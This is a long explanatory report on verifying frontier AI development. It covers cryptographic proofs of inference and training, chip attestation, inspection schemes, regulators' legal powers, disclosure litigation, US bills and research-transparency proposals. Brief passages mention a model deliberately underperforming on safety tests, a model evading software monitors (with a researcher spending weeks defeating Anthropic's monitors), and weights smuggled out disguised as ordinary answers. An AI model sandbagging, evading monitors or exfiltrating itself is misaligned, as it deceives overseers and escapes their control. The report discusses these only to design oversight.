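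Checking a single answer is easier than checking months of training. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a method in which a company saves small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates an answer. Someone else with the same model can later check these fingerprints using a fraction of the original computation. In tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs the model's weights, so the method suits downloadable models better than secret ones.

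*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to all the intermediate steps of a calculation, then reveals a few at random. This cut the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds on models including Llama-2-7B. As with re-running segments of training, the sample might miss a small cheat.

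A zero-knowledge proof covers the whole calculation and reveals nothing about the weights. The company's software expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations, then produces a file that nobody could feasibly create unless the equations held. Anyone can check the file, but until recently producing one for a large model was too slow to be practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that one earlier system took up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

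In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype called FlashProve, built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then produce a proof for each answer, which a customer can check without a specialised chip.

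The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). One Nvidia H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that producing the proofs took roughly 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

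Proofs take too much computation for any company to prove every answer, but it doesn't have to. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of answers, demanding proofs of 300 random answers would catch it about 95% of the time. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of the maximum length would take one chip about 47 minutes. The customers already have the answers, so the company couldn't change them after learning which ones it had to prove.

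With this, a body such as AISI could test a model under a published commitment, and a regulator could then check that customers were getting the same model. An evaluator inside a company could also check that staff were using the model it had tested.

FlashProve isn't ready for this yet. Its limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 words, whereas an AI agent may read and write many thousands of words during one task. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone still has to check that by hand.

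### From answers to training

Proving an entire training run in zero knowledge is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey led by researchers at the think tank RAND, reports an estimate that it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the cost is this high because existing methods try to prove everything. In June 2026 they published a design that proves only randomly chosen steps.

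Before training, the developer cryptographically commits to its data, its starting weights and the model's architecture. During training, it also commits to intermediate results, while a device on the network cables separately records hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks a training step, and the developer re-runs it and proves in zero knowledge that the result fits both its commitments and the recorded traffic. Without the network device, the developer could commit to a consistent record of a training run that never took place.

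They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a training run like Llama 3.1's, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Nobody has built it yet. They list 13 open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It leaves out much of how companies build their best models today, so the cost estimate is best treated as a target.

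### Secure hardware

Attestation relies on the chip instead of a mathematical proof. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with that key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which program is running.

Companies already sell chips with these features. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using them to make customers' data readable only on servers whose trustworthiness can be verified. Attestation also avoids FlashProve's enormous overhead for each answer. Scher and Thiergart propose using attestation for safety tests. The developer's weights and the evaluator's questions would go into a sealed environment that ran only code both sides had approved. This would keep the weights hidden from the evaluator and the questions, which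 might be classified, hidden from the developer.

The main weakness of attestation is that everyone has to trust the chipmaker and how it manages its keys. A company or government that physically owns a chip may also be able to extract the key, and could then sign anything. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions generally aren't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Attestation is therefore good enough for a bank that wants to know which model it is paying for, but not for two governments that suspect each other of cheating.

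### Looking for a hidden training run

All these methods check work that the company has declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors have to examine the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips pause at random moments, hash the part of the model in their memory and store the hash. An inspector would then visit a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the company would have to provide the record of a legitimate training run that led to it.

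Suppose a company with 100,000 H100 chips secretly continued a training run by 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly more than California's compute threshold. The extra work would occupy about 4,000 of the chips for a year. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting about 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching the company within a month of the run's end. Catching a secret run the size of GPT-3, which is about 400 times smaller, would take about 24,000 inspections a year. The method therefore works best on the biggest runs, which usually matter most.

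Shavit estimated that policing training runs of 10^25 operations across 10 million chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the scheme was only a design, and it can't cover chips that lack the necessary security features or that nobody has tracked since their sale.

Inspectors could also add up the computation the chips have done, though even a small unexplained remainder could conceal the training of a large model. If inspectors could account for 95% of the time of 100,000 H100 chips, the other 5% would come to 3.6 million chip-hours over 30 days. At full speed, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would pass the EU's threshold in the first month and California's in about eight months. Real training runs more slowly, so reaching either threshold would take longer.

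Limits on network traffic could prevent some kinds of AI training. Training a large model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while serving customers mostly requires sending text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. The limits would become less effective if methods of training over slow connections improved, and they wouldn't stop a company from using the chips to generate training data for another site.

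Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to slow the theft of model weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the servers now send out about a terabyte of text a day, so a thief could disguise weights as ordinary answers. At that rate, the thief could extract a 405-billion-parameter model, which takes up 810 gigabytes, in under a day. They propose re-running answers with the same random seed and flagging words the model was very unlikely to have chosen.

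Measurements from outside the chips reveal less but are harder to fake. Power meters can roughly indicate chip activity without exposing code or weights, which makes them attractive to rival governments. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training.

The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras. They could start immediately if governments let them in, and Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

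| Method | Cost | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of training | 1.3% of training compute for quick tests, plus the re-runs | Experiments on small models |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time | Working prototype for short requests to a 400-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Estimated at 2–10% of the training budget | Design; earlier systems have proved single fine-tuning steps |
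| Attestation by secure hardware | Suitable chips, and new ones where existing chips are insecure | On the market, but vulnerable to physical attack |
| Hashes stored on chips | Estimated at 232 inspectors worldwide | Design |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor hardware changes | Design |
| Counting chips on site | Inspectors, cameras and permission to enter | Possible now |

### What technical checks can't establish

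Checks inside declared data centres cannot rule out undeclared ones. A government could keep chips in an unmarked building, or a company could rent them through a subsidiary. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, since only a few companies make advanced chips. But this would miss chips sold before tracking began. Baker and colleagues therefore combine three technical approaches (security features in chips, taps on network cables and sensors) with three that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The human methods are the closest to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

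A proof that a test produced a certain score doesn't show that the test measured the right thing. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how a company could prove that a model with secret weights had earned its published score. If the model had deliberately underperformed, the proof would confirm the misleadingly low score. The model might also have trained on the test questions. Those questions would make up a tiny part of the training data, and the methods of Choi and colleagues are most likely to miss small additions.

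The same problem affects figures that companies publish about themselves. Anthropic could in principle prove the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, but no proof could show which of METR's analyses of those scores was right. Similarly, proving how many chip-hours a project used would not show whether the project was really safety research.

A safety argument depends even more on judgement. A company might argue that its agents are safe because software monitors everything they do. Attestation could show that the monitoring software was running, and a committed log could show that nobody had deleted any alerts, but neither would show that the monitors could catch a model trying to evade them. METR's researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors by spending several weeks trying to defeat them.

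## Legal powers to compel, withhold and release information

METR's researcher could attack Anthropic's monitors only because the company had invited METR in. A regulator needs powers that don't depend on an invitation. If it suspects that a developer's published summary understates the result of a test for dangerous capabilities, it needs the raw results, and usually the model too, so that its staff can repeat the test. It needs to question employees, because records rarely show why a test stopped early. If the company has redacted the relevant passage, someone must have the authority to decide whether the public should see it. The regulator also needs the right to publish its findings, and the penalties for lying must be large enough to deter it.

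These powers depend on one another. A heavy fine for false statements deters nobody if officials never see the records that would expose them.

### What regulators can do now

| | Documents and models | Questions to staff | Redactions | Publication | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | By subpoena, during an investigation | By subpoena | Nobody has the job of reviewing them | Anonymised yearly reports | $1 million per violation |
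| New York, from 2027 | By subpoena; the new office may also consider requiring more reports | By subpoena | As in California | Anonymised yearly reports and a list of registered developers | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2027 | By subpoena; auditors examine the company from 2028 | By subpoena | As in California | Anonymised yearly reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Office | On request, including access to the model | No express power | It receives the full reports | It must protect trade secrets | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
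| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Only by agreement | Only by agreement | No role | Its own test results | None |

State attorneys general can generally subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating a company, but they need a reason to investigate. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand any information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. If that information isn't enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, and it can require the company to restrict or withdraw a model.

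CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests unreleased American models only because their developers agree. It has published results for DeepSeek's models without needing permission, since anyone can download those models.

Officials also need to understand the information they obtain. In 2025 the European Commission said that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of resources and talent, and notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Developers recruit such experts too. According to the biographies in the study of SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one of the study's writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory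 group has joined OpenAI.

### Trade secrets and compensation

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment, and a trade secret can count as property. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data on its pesticides, and sued over a law that let the agency publish the data and use them when assessing competitors' products. The Supreme Court considered what kind of action the government had taken, how much it cost Monsanto, and whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy.

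The last factor decided the case. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that such data would stay confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted from 1978 on, because it knew the agency might disclose them and submitted them anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

Legislators should therefore be careful about what they promise AI companies. California exempts developers' confidential summaries on internal use from public-records requests. If the state later published summaries it already held, developers could argue that they were in the same position as Monsanto in the 1970s. A law that provided from the start for summaries to become public after two years would be much safer.

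Monsanto got something in return for its data, but it is less clear that AI companies do, because no American developer needs a licence to sell a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit, and noted that raisins, unlike pesticides, aren't dangerous. A state would have to argue that frontier models are more like pesticides.

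Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this would be a taking of the companies' property, because publication would have destroyed the value of their recipes and the state had little evidence that smokers would benefit. An AI law that required developers to publish their training methods in full would have the same weakness unless the state could explain what the public would do with them. Showing the methods to a regulator in confidence does much less damage, since a secret keeps most of its value as long as competitors don't see it.

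A company must also show that it has a trade secret at stake. xAI is challenging California's training-data law, AB 2013, and Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the law exposes "fiercely protected" trade secrets without compensation. The trial judge refused to block the law. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, he found that xAI hadn't shown that the law would affect any trade secrets.

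### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak, and courts apply a stricter or looser test depending on what the company is required to say. The loosest test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

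In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. It refused because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is more relevant to AI. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these requirements probably forced companies to express opinions on contested questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. California later agreed not to enforce the requirements.

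xAI's case is now before the same court. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system available to Californians, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, count 12 categories of information, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI argues that the law fails the intermediate test for commercial speech, which requires a substantial state interest and a law that directly serves it without going much further than necessary. It also argues that terms such as "dataset" are too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Bernal found xAI unlikely to win on any of its constitutional claims.

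On appeal, California's attorney general argued that the law gives consumers facts they can use to choose between models, and called this "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) has the quotation). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the law, argues that transparency laws can break the large developers' monopoly on information about their systems. The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

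A ruling on climate disclosure may matter for AI safety laws. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit let California keep requiring large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It also held that two other requirements probably violated the First Amendment, as *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains. One required companies to report indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. The other required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) calls the decision a partial victory for the US Chamber of Commerce and the other business groups that sued.

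SB 53 looks vulnerable because it has the same revenue threshold and also requires companies to publish accounts of risk. The state does have better arguments for this law, since a developer describes its own product and tests, and preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a state interest can be. A court could still ask whether requiring a company to publish its opinion about a remote danger is the narrowest way to prevent that danger.

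Requirements to disclose measurements, such as the number of times a model completed a step in making a pathogen, are probably the safest from legal challenge. But outside experts can't dispute a company's reasoning without seeing it. A legislature worried that courts would strike down a requirement to publish that reasoning could instead require companies to give it to a regulator in confidence. It could then have the regulator publish an assessment in its own words, since the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech.

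### Competition law and export control

Some of the most useful disclosures are between rivals, but antitrust law makes companies nervous about sharing information this way. American courts usually weigh an information exchange's harm to competition against its benefits. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court allowed a case to proceed against oil companies that had shared details of their employees' pay. The exchange was suspicious because the data were current and specific and the employees couldn't see them. Old, aggregated or public information causes less concern.

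If OpenAI and Anthropic privately told each other how much computing power they planned to use for research, they would risk breaking antitrust law, especially if both then slowed down. If a law instead required every large developer to publish the percentage of its computing power that went to research last quarter, the companies would not be making an agreement. An intermediary could also collect the figures and release averages. American antitrust agencies once promised not to challenge most exchanges in which a third party gathered the data, the data were more than three months old, and each average covered at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25% of it. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, and an industry with about five leading developers could barely have met its conditions.

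Congress can also exempt some information sharing from antitrust law. A 2015 law protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats, and a similar rule could cover information about how models evade safeguards. It would have to exclude prices, release dates and plans for growth, or companies could form a cartel under the pretext of safety.

Export controls can also restrict who may see information. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an assessor might need a licence before a foreign employee could read certain files. The rules mostly exempt published information, so a company could sometimes post a document online more easily than send it to a single researcher in Beijing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would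 have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.

The best-known case on export control and publication is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the government told him he needed a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding. The three defects are still a useful checklist for any law that lets officials stop a publication.

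### Weaknesses that nobody will name

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December describes a hard case for anyone who favours disclosure. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

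The case for withholding methods of breaking encryption is very strong. A company can often fix a software bug within weeks, but replacing a widely used form of encryption takes years. Anyone who learned how to break it in the meantime could attack systems that had not yet switched and decrypt messages they had recorded earlier.

Whether to name the algorithms is a closer question. A hospital with ten systems to replace would like to know which to replace first, and cryptocurrency owners whether their holdings are safe. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures may or may not be affected. But naming an algorithm would show hostile governments where to point their own models, and the advice to switch to the new standards is the same whichever algorithm is weak.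 The companies were probably right not to name the algorithms, at least until the most important systems have switched.

The secrecy of the dates is hardest to justify. They could reveal something about how fast the models are improving, but they are also the only way to check that the companies reported "promptly". The companies could have published a cryptographic hash of a dated record, so that anyone could check the record once it was safe to release. Officials' statements left the public confused about how serious the danger was. On 2 December three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate notice from the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". According to The Rupture Brief, Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

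This kind of secrecy has a precedent. In 1974 IBM researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They made the cipher they were designing more resistant to it and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. This gave defenders about 16 years before two Israeli academics rediscovered the method and published it around 1990. IBM confirmed only in 1994 that it had known of the method and kept it secret. AI models may well shorten the time before such a secret is rediscovered, which is a reason to set a date for reviewing it.

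Nobody outside the two companies and the government can tell whether they made the right decision about what to disclose and what to withhold. The government isn't neutral either, because its intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so that they can exploit them. The United States has a formal process for deciding when to do so. When a company and its regulator both benefit from secrecy, a third party needs to see the information they withhold.

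### Who should decide what stays secret

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company decides | It is fast, and the staff know which details are dangerous | The company also knows which details are embarrassing |
| An assessor notes that something is missing | Readers know how far to trust the report | The missing evidence stays missing |
| A regulator rules on each cut | It can order publication | It needs expert staff and may have its own reasons for secrecy |
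| An expert tribunal rules | It can be independent of the company and the agency | It is slower, and few people are qualified |
| Everything comes out after a delay | Nobody has to win an argument about each passage | It comes too late for some purposes, and some dangers last |

The company usually decides what information to release or withhold. METR's experience at Anthropic shows the value and limits of an assessor's note, since METR could say that most of the best evidence was missing but could not provide it.

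Chemical regulation offers a tested way for a regulator to rule on confidentiality claims. For decades American companies could mark almost anything they sent the EPA as confidential, and in 2005 the Government Accountability Office found that about 95% of notices about new chemicals contained such claims. Congress tightened the law in 2016. Companies must now justify most claims, and the EPA must review every claim about a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the others. A claim lapses after ten years unless the company renews it. Health and safety studies mostly get no protection. An AI law could do the same by presuming that safety test results are public and requiring companies to justify each exception. A ten-year term would be far too long for AI, where a year-old training method may already be out of date.

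A tribunal suits cases where the agency has its own interest. The United States has a panel of senior officials that hears appeals against decisions to keep documents classified, and it has often overruled the agencies. A similar panel for AI might include a cryptographer, a biologist and a judge, all with security clearance. It could have reviewed the December findings without telling anyone else which algorithm was weak.

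Delaying publication works best for commercial secrets. The Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility about two years after each loan, because immediate publication could start a run on the bank. A six-month delay might be enough for figures on computing power. A recipe for a pathogen will be just as dangerous in ten years, so someone still has to decide whether to publish that kind of information at all.

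### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) notes that the bill would also have written existing federal programmes into law, including CAISI, which would have received up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and been allowed to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the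 draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The two members then wrote a tougher bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and introduced it on 23 July. It keeps the familiar framework, transparency report and incident reports. Its other main provisions cover outside checks, emergency orders and fines.

- A company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, with revenue above $50 million, must hire a yearly compliance auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff.
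- A company that has spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, must also hire an assessor licensed by the government. The assessor reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as on whether it follows its own rules.
- The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days. Later ones last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them.
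- Most violations cost up to $1 million for each day they continue. Violating an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does it wilfully can go to prison.

Because the bill's fine accrues daily, a company with $2 billion in revenue that published its transparency report 60 days late could owe $60 million. That equals the European maximum, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. The bill also covers stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt, which closes the largest gap in the states' definition of an incident. It forbids a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in a transparency report, which could cover a statement that is literally true.

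The bill's rules on redaction are better than the states' but uneven. A company that redacts part of a framework or transparency report must send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only federal officials and participating state attorneys general can challenge a redaction in a licensed assessor's report as too broad, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days. This procedure doesn't cover frameworks, transparency reports or compliance audits. The bill also lets companies choose and pay their own auditors and assessors, although payment to a compliance auditor can't depend on the audit's result.

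The LessWrong post's main objection is that the bill barely establishes the Under Secretary's office. The bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions, with no budget or special hiring powers, and gives the office 180 days to write most of its rules. The office can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. The bill doesn't mention CAISI. Compared with their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan gave the regulator far more work and removed its funding.

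### What would happen to the state laws

| | Main new federal power | State laws it would displace |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Required disclosure of catastrophic risks, with a funded CAISI | Laws targeting model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessors, rulings on some redactions, emergency orders | Laws on developers' risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
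| OpenAI's framework | Compulsory CAISI tests that can't block a release | State frontier laws, after Congress copies their main duties |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the FRONTIER Act's targets. But the bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which could lead to long legal disputes over whether existing duties count as new. California's protection of employees who report dangers would probably survive, because the bill covers disclosures made by developers. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the bill covers information about training only where it relates to catastrophic risk, which AB 2013 isn't about.

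The bill's uniform standards would save companies some work, even though the three existing state laws share most of their wording. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, praises it for setting such standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", but that patchwork is mainly a worry about the future. The bill would also end New York's power to strengthen its rules without a new statute and rule out any experiments by other states.

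OpenAI published its own framework on 2 June, and the critique by the Institute for Security and Technology examines it line by line. Under what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", Congress would adopt the main duties of the three state laws and then override the states. CAISI would have to test each frontier model before release, but the company could release the model whatever the result, or if CAISI missed its deadline. The tests would still produce evidence, but only if CAISI had enough staff to finish them in time. On 10 June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

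The institute's strongest criticism is that companies could go years with neither working state laws nor a working federal regime. Congress can override state laws in a day, but test methods, definitions and qualified assessors take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act creates the same risk, because developers wouldn't have to publish a federal framework until at least a year after it passed. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

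Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford took a narrower, bipartisan approach on 24 September, announcing a bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already has investigators and lawyers, so it could start sooner than a new office. It can also order companies to answer detailed questions under oath, and did so in 2024 to study AI partnerships, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its expertise is in consumer protection and competition, so it would need help to judge a test for biological weapons.

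None of this is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Like the whistleblower bill, these bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027. The laws in New York and Illinois will have taken effect by then.

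## Proposals for opening frontier research

Under every law and bill described so far, a developer keeps its research private and publishes documents about the risks. Under other proposals, outsiders would see more of the research itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's exit agreement, helped write a modest proposal and the most far-reaching one.

### Four modest measures

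In October 2024, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed four measures in TIME magazine. Governments could require each one by law, or companies could adopt it voluntarily.

- A company would announce each major new capability on first observing it, without revealing its methods. The company's own safety plan would define "major", so a developer with loose thresholds would have less to announce.
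- Companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI already did this to some extent. If a chatbot flatters a politician, such a document helps users tell whether the company intended it, and researchers can collect the unintended cases and study them.
- Companies would publish their safety cases, including those for internal models, with redactions to protect trade secrets. No regulator would have to approve them. The aim is to let scientists and the public find the weak points.
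- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks would get the protections in the final version of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

California has since protected some of these employees. The summaries in its transparency reports are a poor substitute for published safety cases. None of the three state laws requires a company to announce a capability during development or to publish the principles behind a model's training. Even if a company did all four things, its methods would stay secret.

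### A deal with China as the starting point

By July 2026 Kokotajlo was arguing for something much more radical. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which he wrote with five others, describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI smarter than people in every way) until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group also wants to spread power across more companies and countries.

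The scenario depends on the United States and China agreeing to move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that both governments could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, gives the project's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

The project's transparency plan compares four regimes that could accompany such a deal. Each must let the two governments verify the agreement without trusting each other and must protect model weights from hostile states. The plan also calls for customers to keep their access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading about it.

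One regime bans AI research that uses large amounts of computing power. Companies would declare their chips and inspectors would visit them, but nobody would need to see any algorithms. There would be no new safety cases to publish. In the scenario, such a halt lasts about six months in 2029. The other three regimes let companies keep training new models.

### Research inside a guarded site

Algorithmic security is the most secretive of the three proposals. Researchers and auditors couldn't leave their secure site or send information out. Only finished weights would leave, and they would go to guarded data centres that run the models for customers. Even the auditors' reports would stay inside, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. Both governments would therefore have to trust the judgement of auditors whose reasons they couldn't examine.

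The plan confines people because one person can often remember a whole algorithmic secret, an unpublished method for building or running better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such secrets. The 20 experts consulted for the paper rated human routes, such as getting an employee to talk, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Some thought an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most current language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

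A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting those methods from the most capable attackers might require shielded buildings, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

Filtered transparency would let researchers come and go. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the site with enough access to enforce the deal and judge safety, and would write reports on what the models could do and how they worked. The public could read redacted versions of these reports that both governments had approved. Depending on how heavy the redactions were, outsiders could learn almost as much as if the research were public, or almost nothing.

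METR's embedded team at Anthropic is the closest existing arrangement, but it works there at the company's invitation, while these auditors would be there under an international agreement.

### How total research transparency would work

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) reduces the project's favourite design to two approximate rules: anyone can see what any AI researcher can see, and anyone can run any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions are weights and customers' data, which would be hidden from the researchers too. Kokotajlo said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that companies would publish basically everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters, while people's conversations with chatbots would stay private.

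The plan physically separates inference from research and development (R&D). Inference data centres would run approved models for customers. Anyone could send a request, but only verified answers from the models could come out. R&D data centres would handle training and experiments. Several companies would share an R&D campus, but each would still own and operate its own data centres there. AI agents that do AI research would also run on the campus, under stricter controls.

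Each campus would keep three databases.

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, the models' internal calculations, some training data and some training settings | No human, including the company's staff |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning | People physically inside the site |
| Transparent public | Everything that enters or leaves the site, including researchers' dealings with the chips and requests from the public | Everyone |

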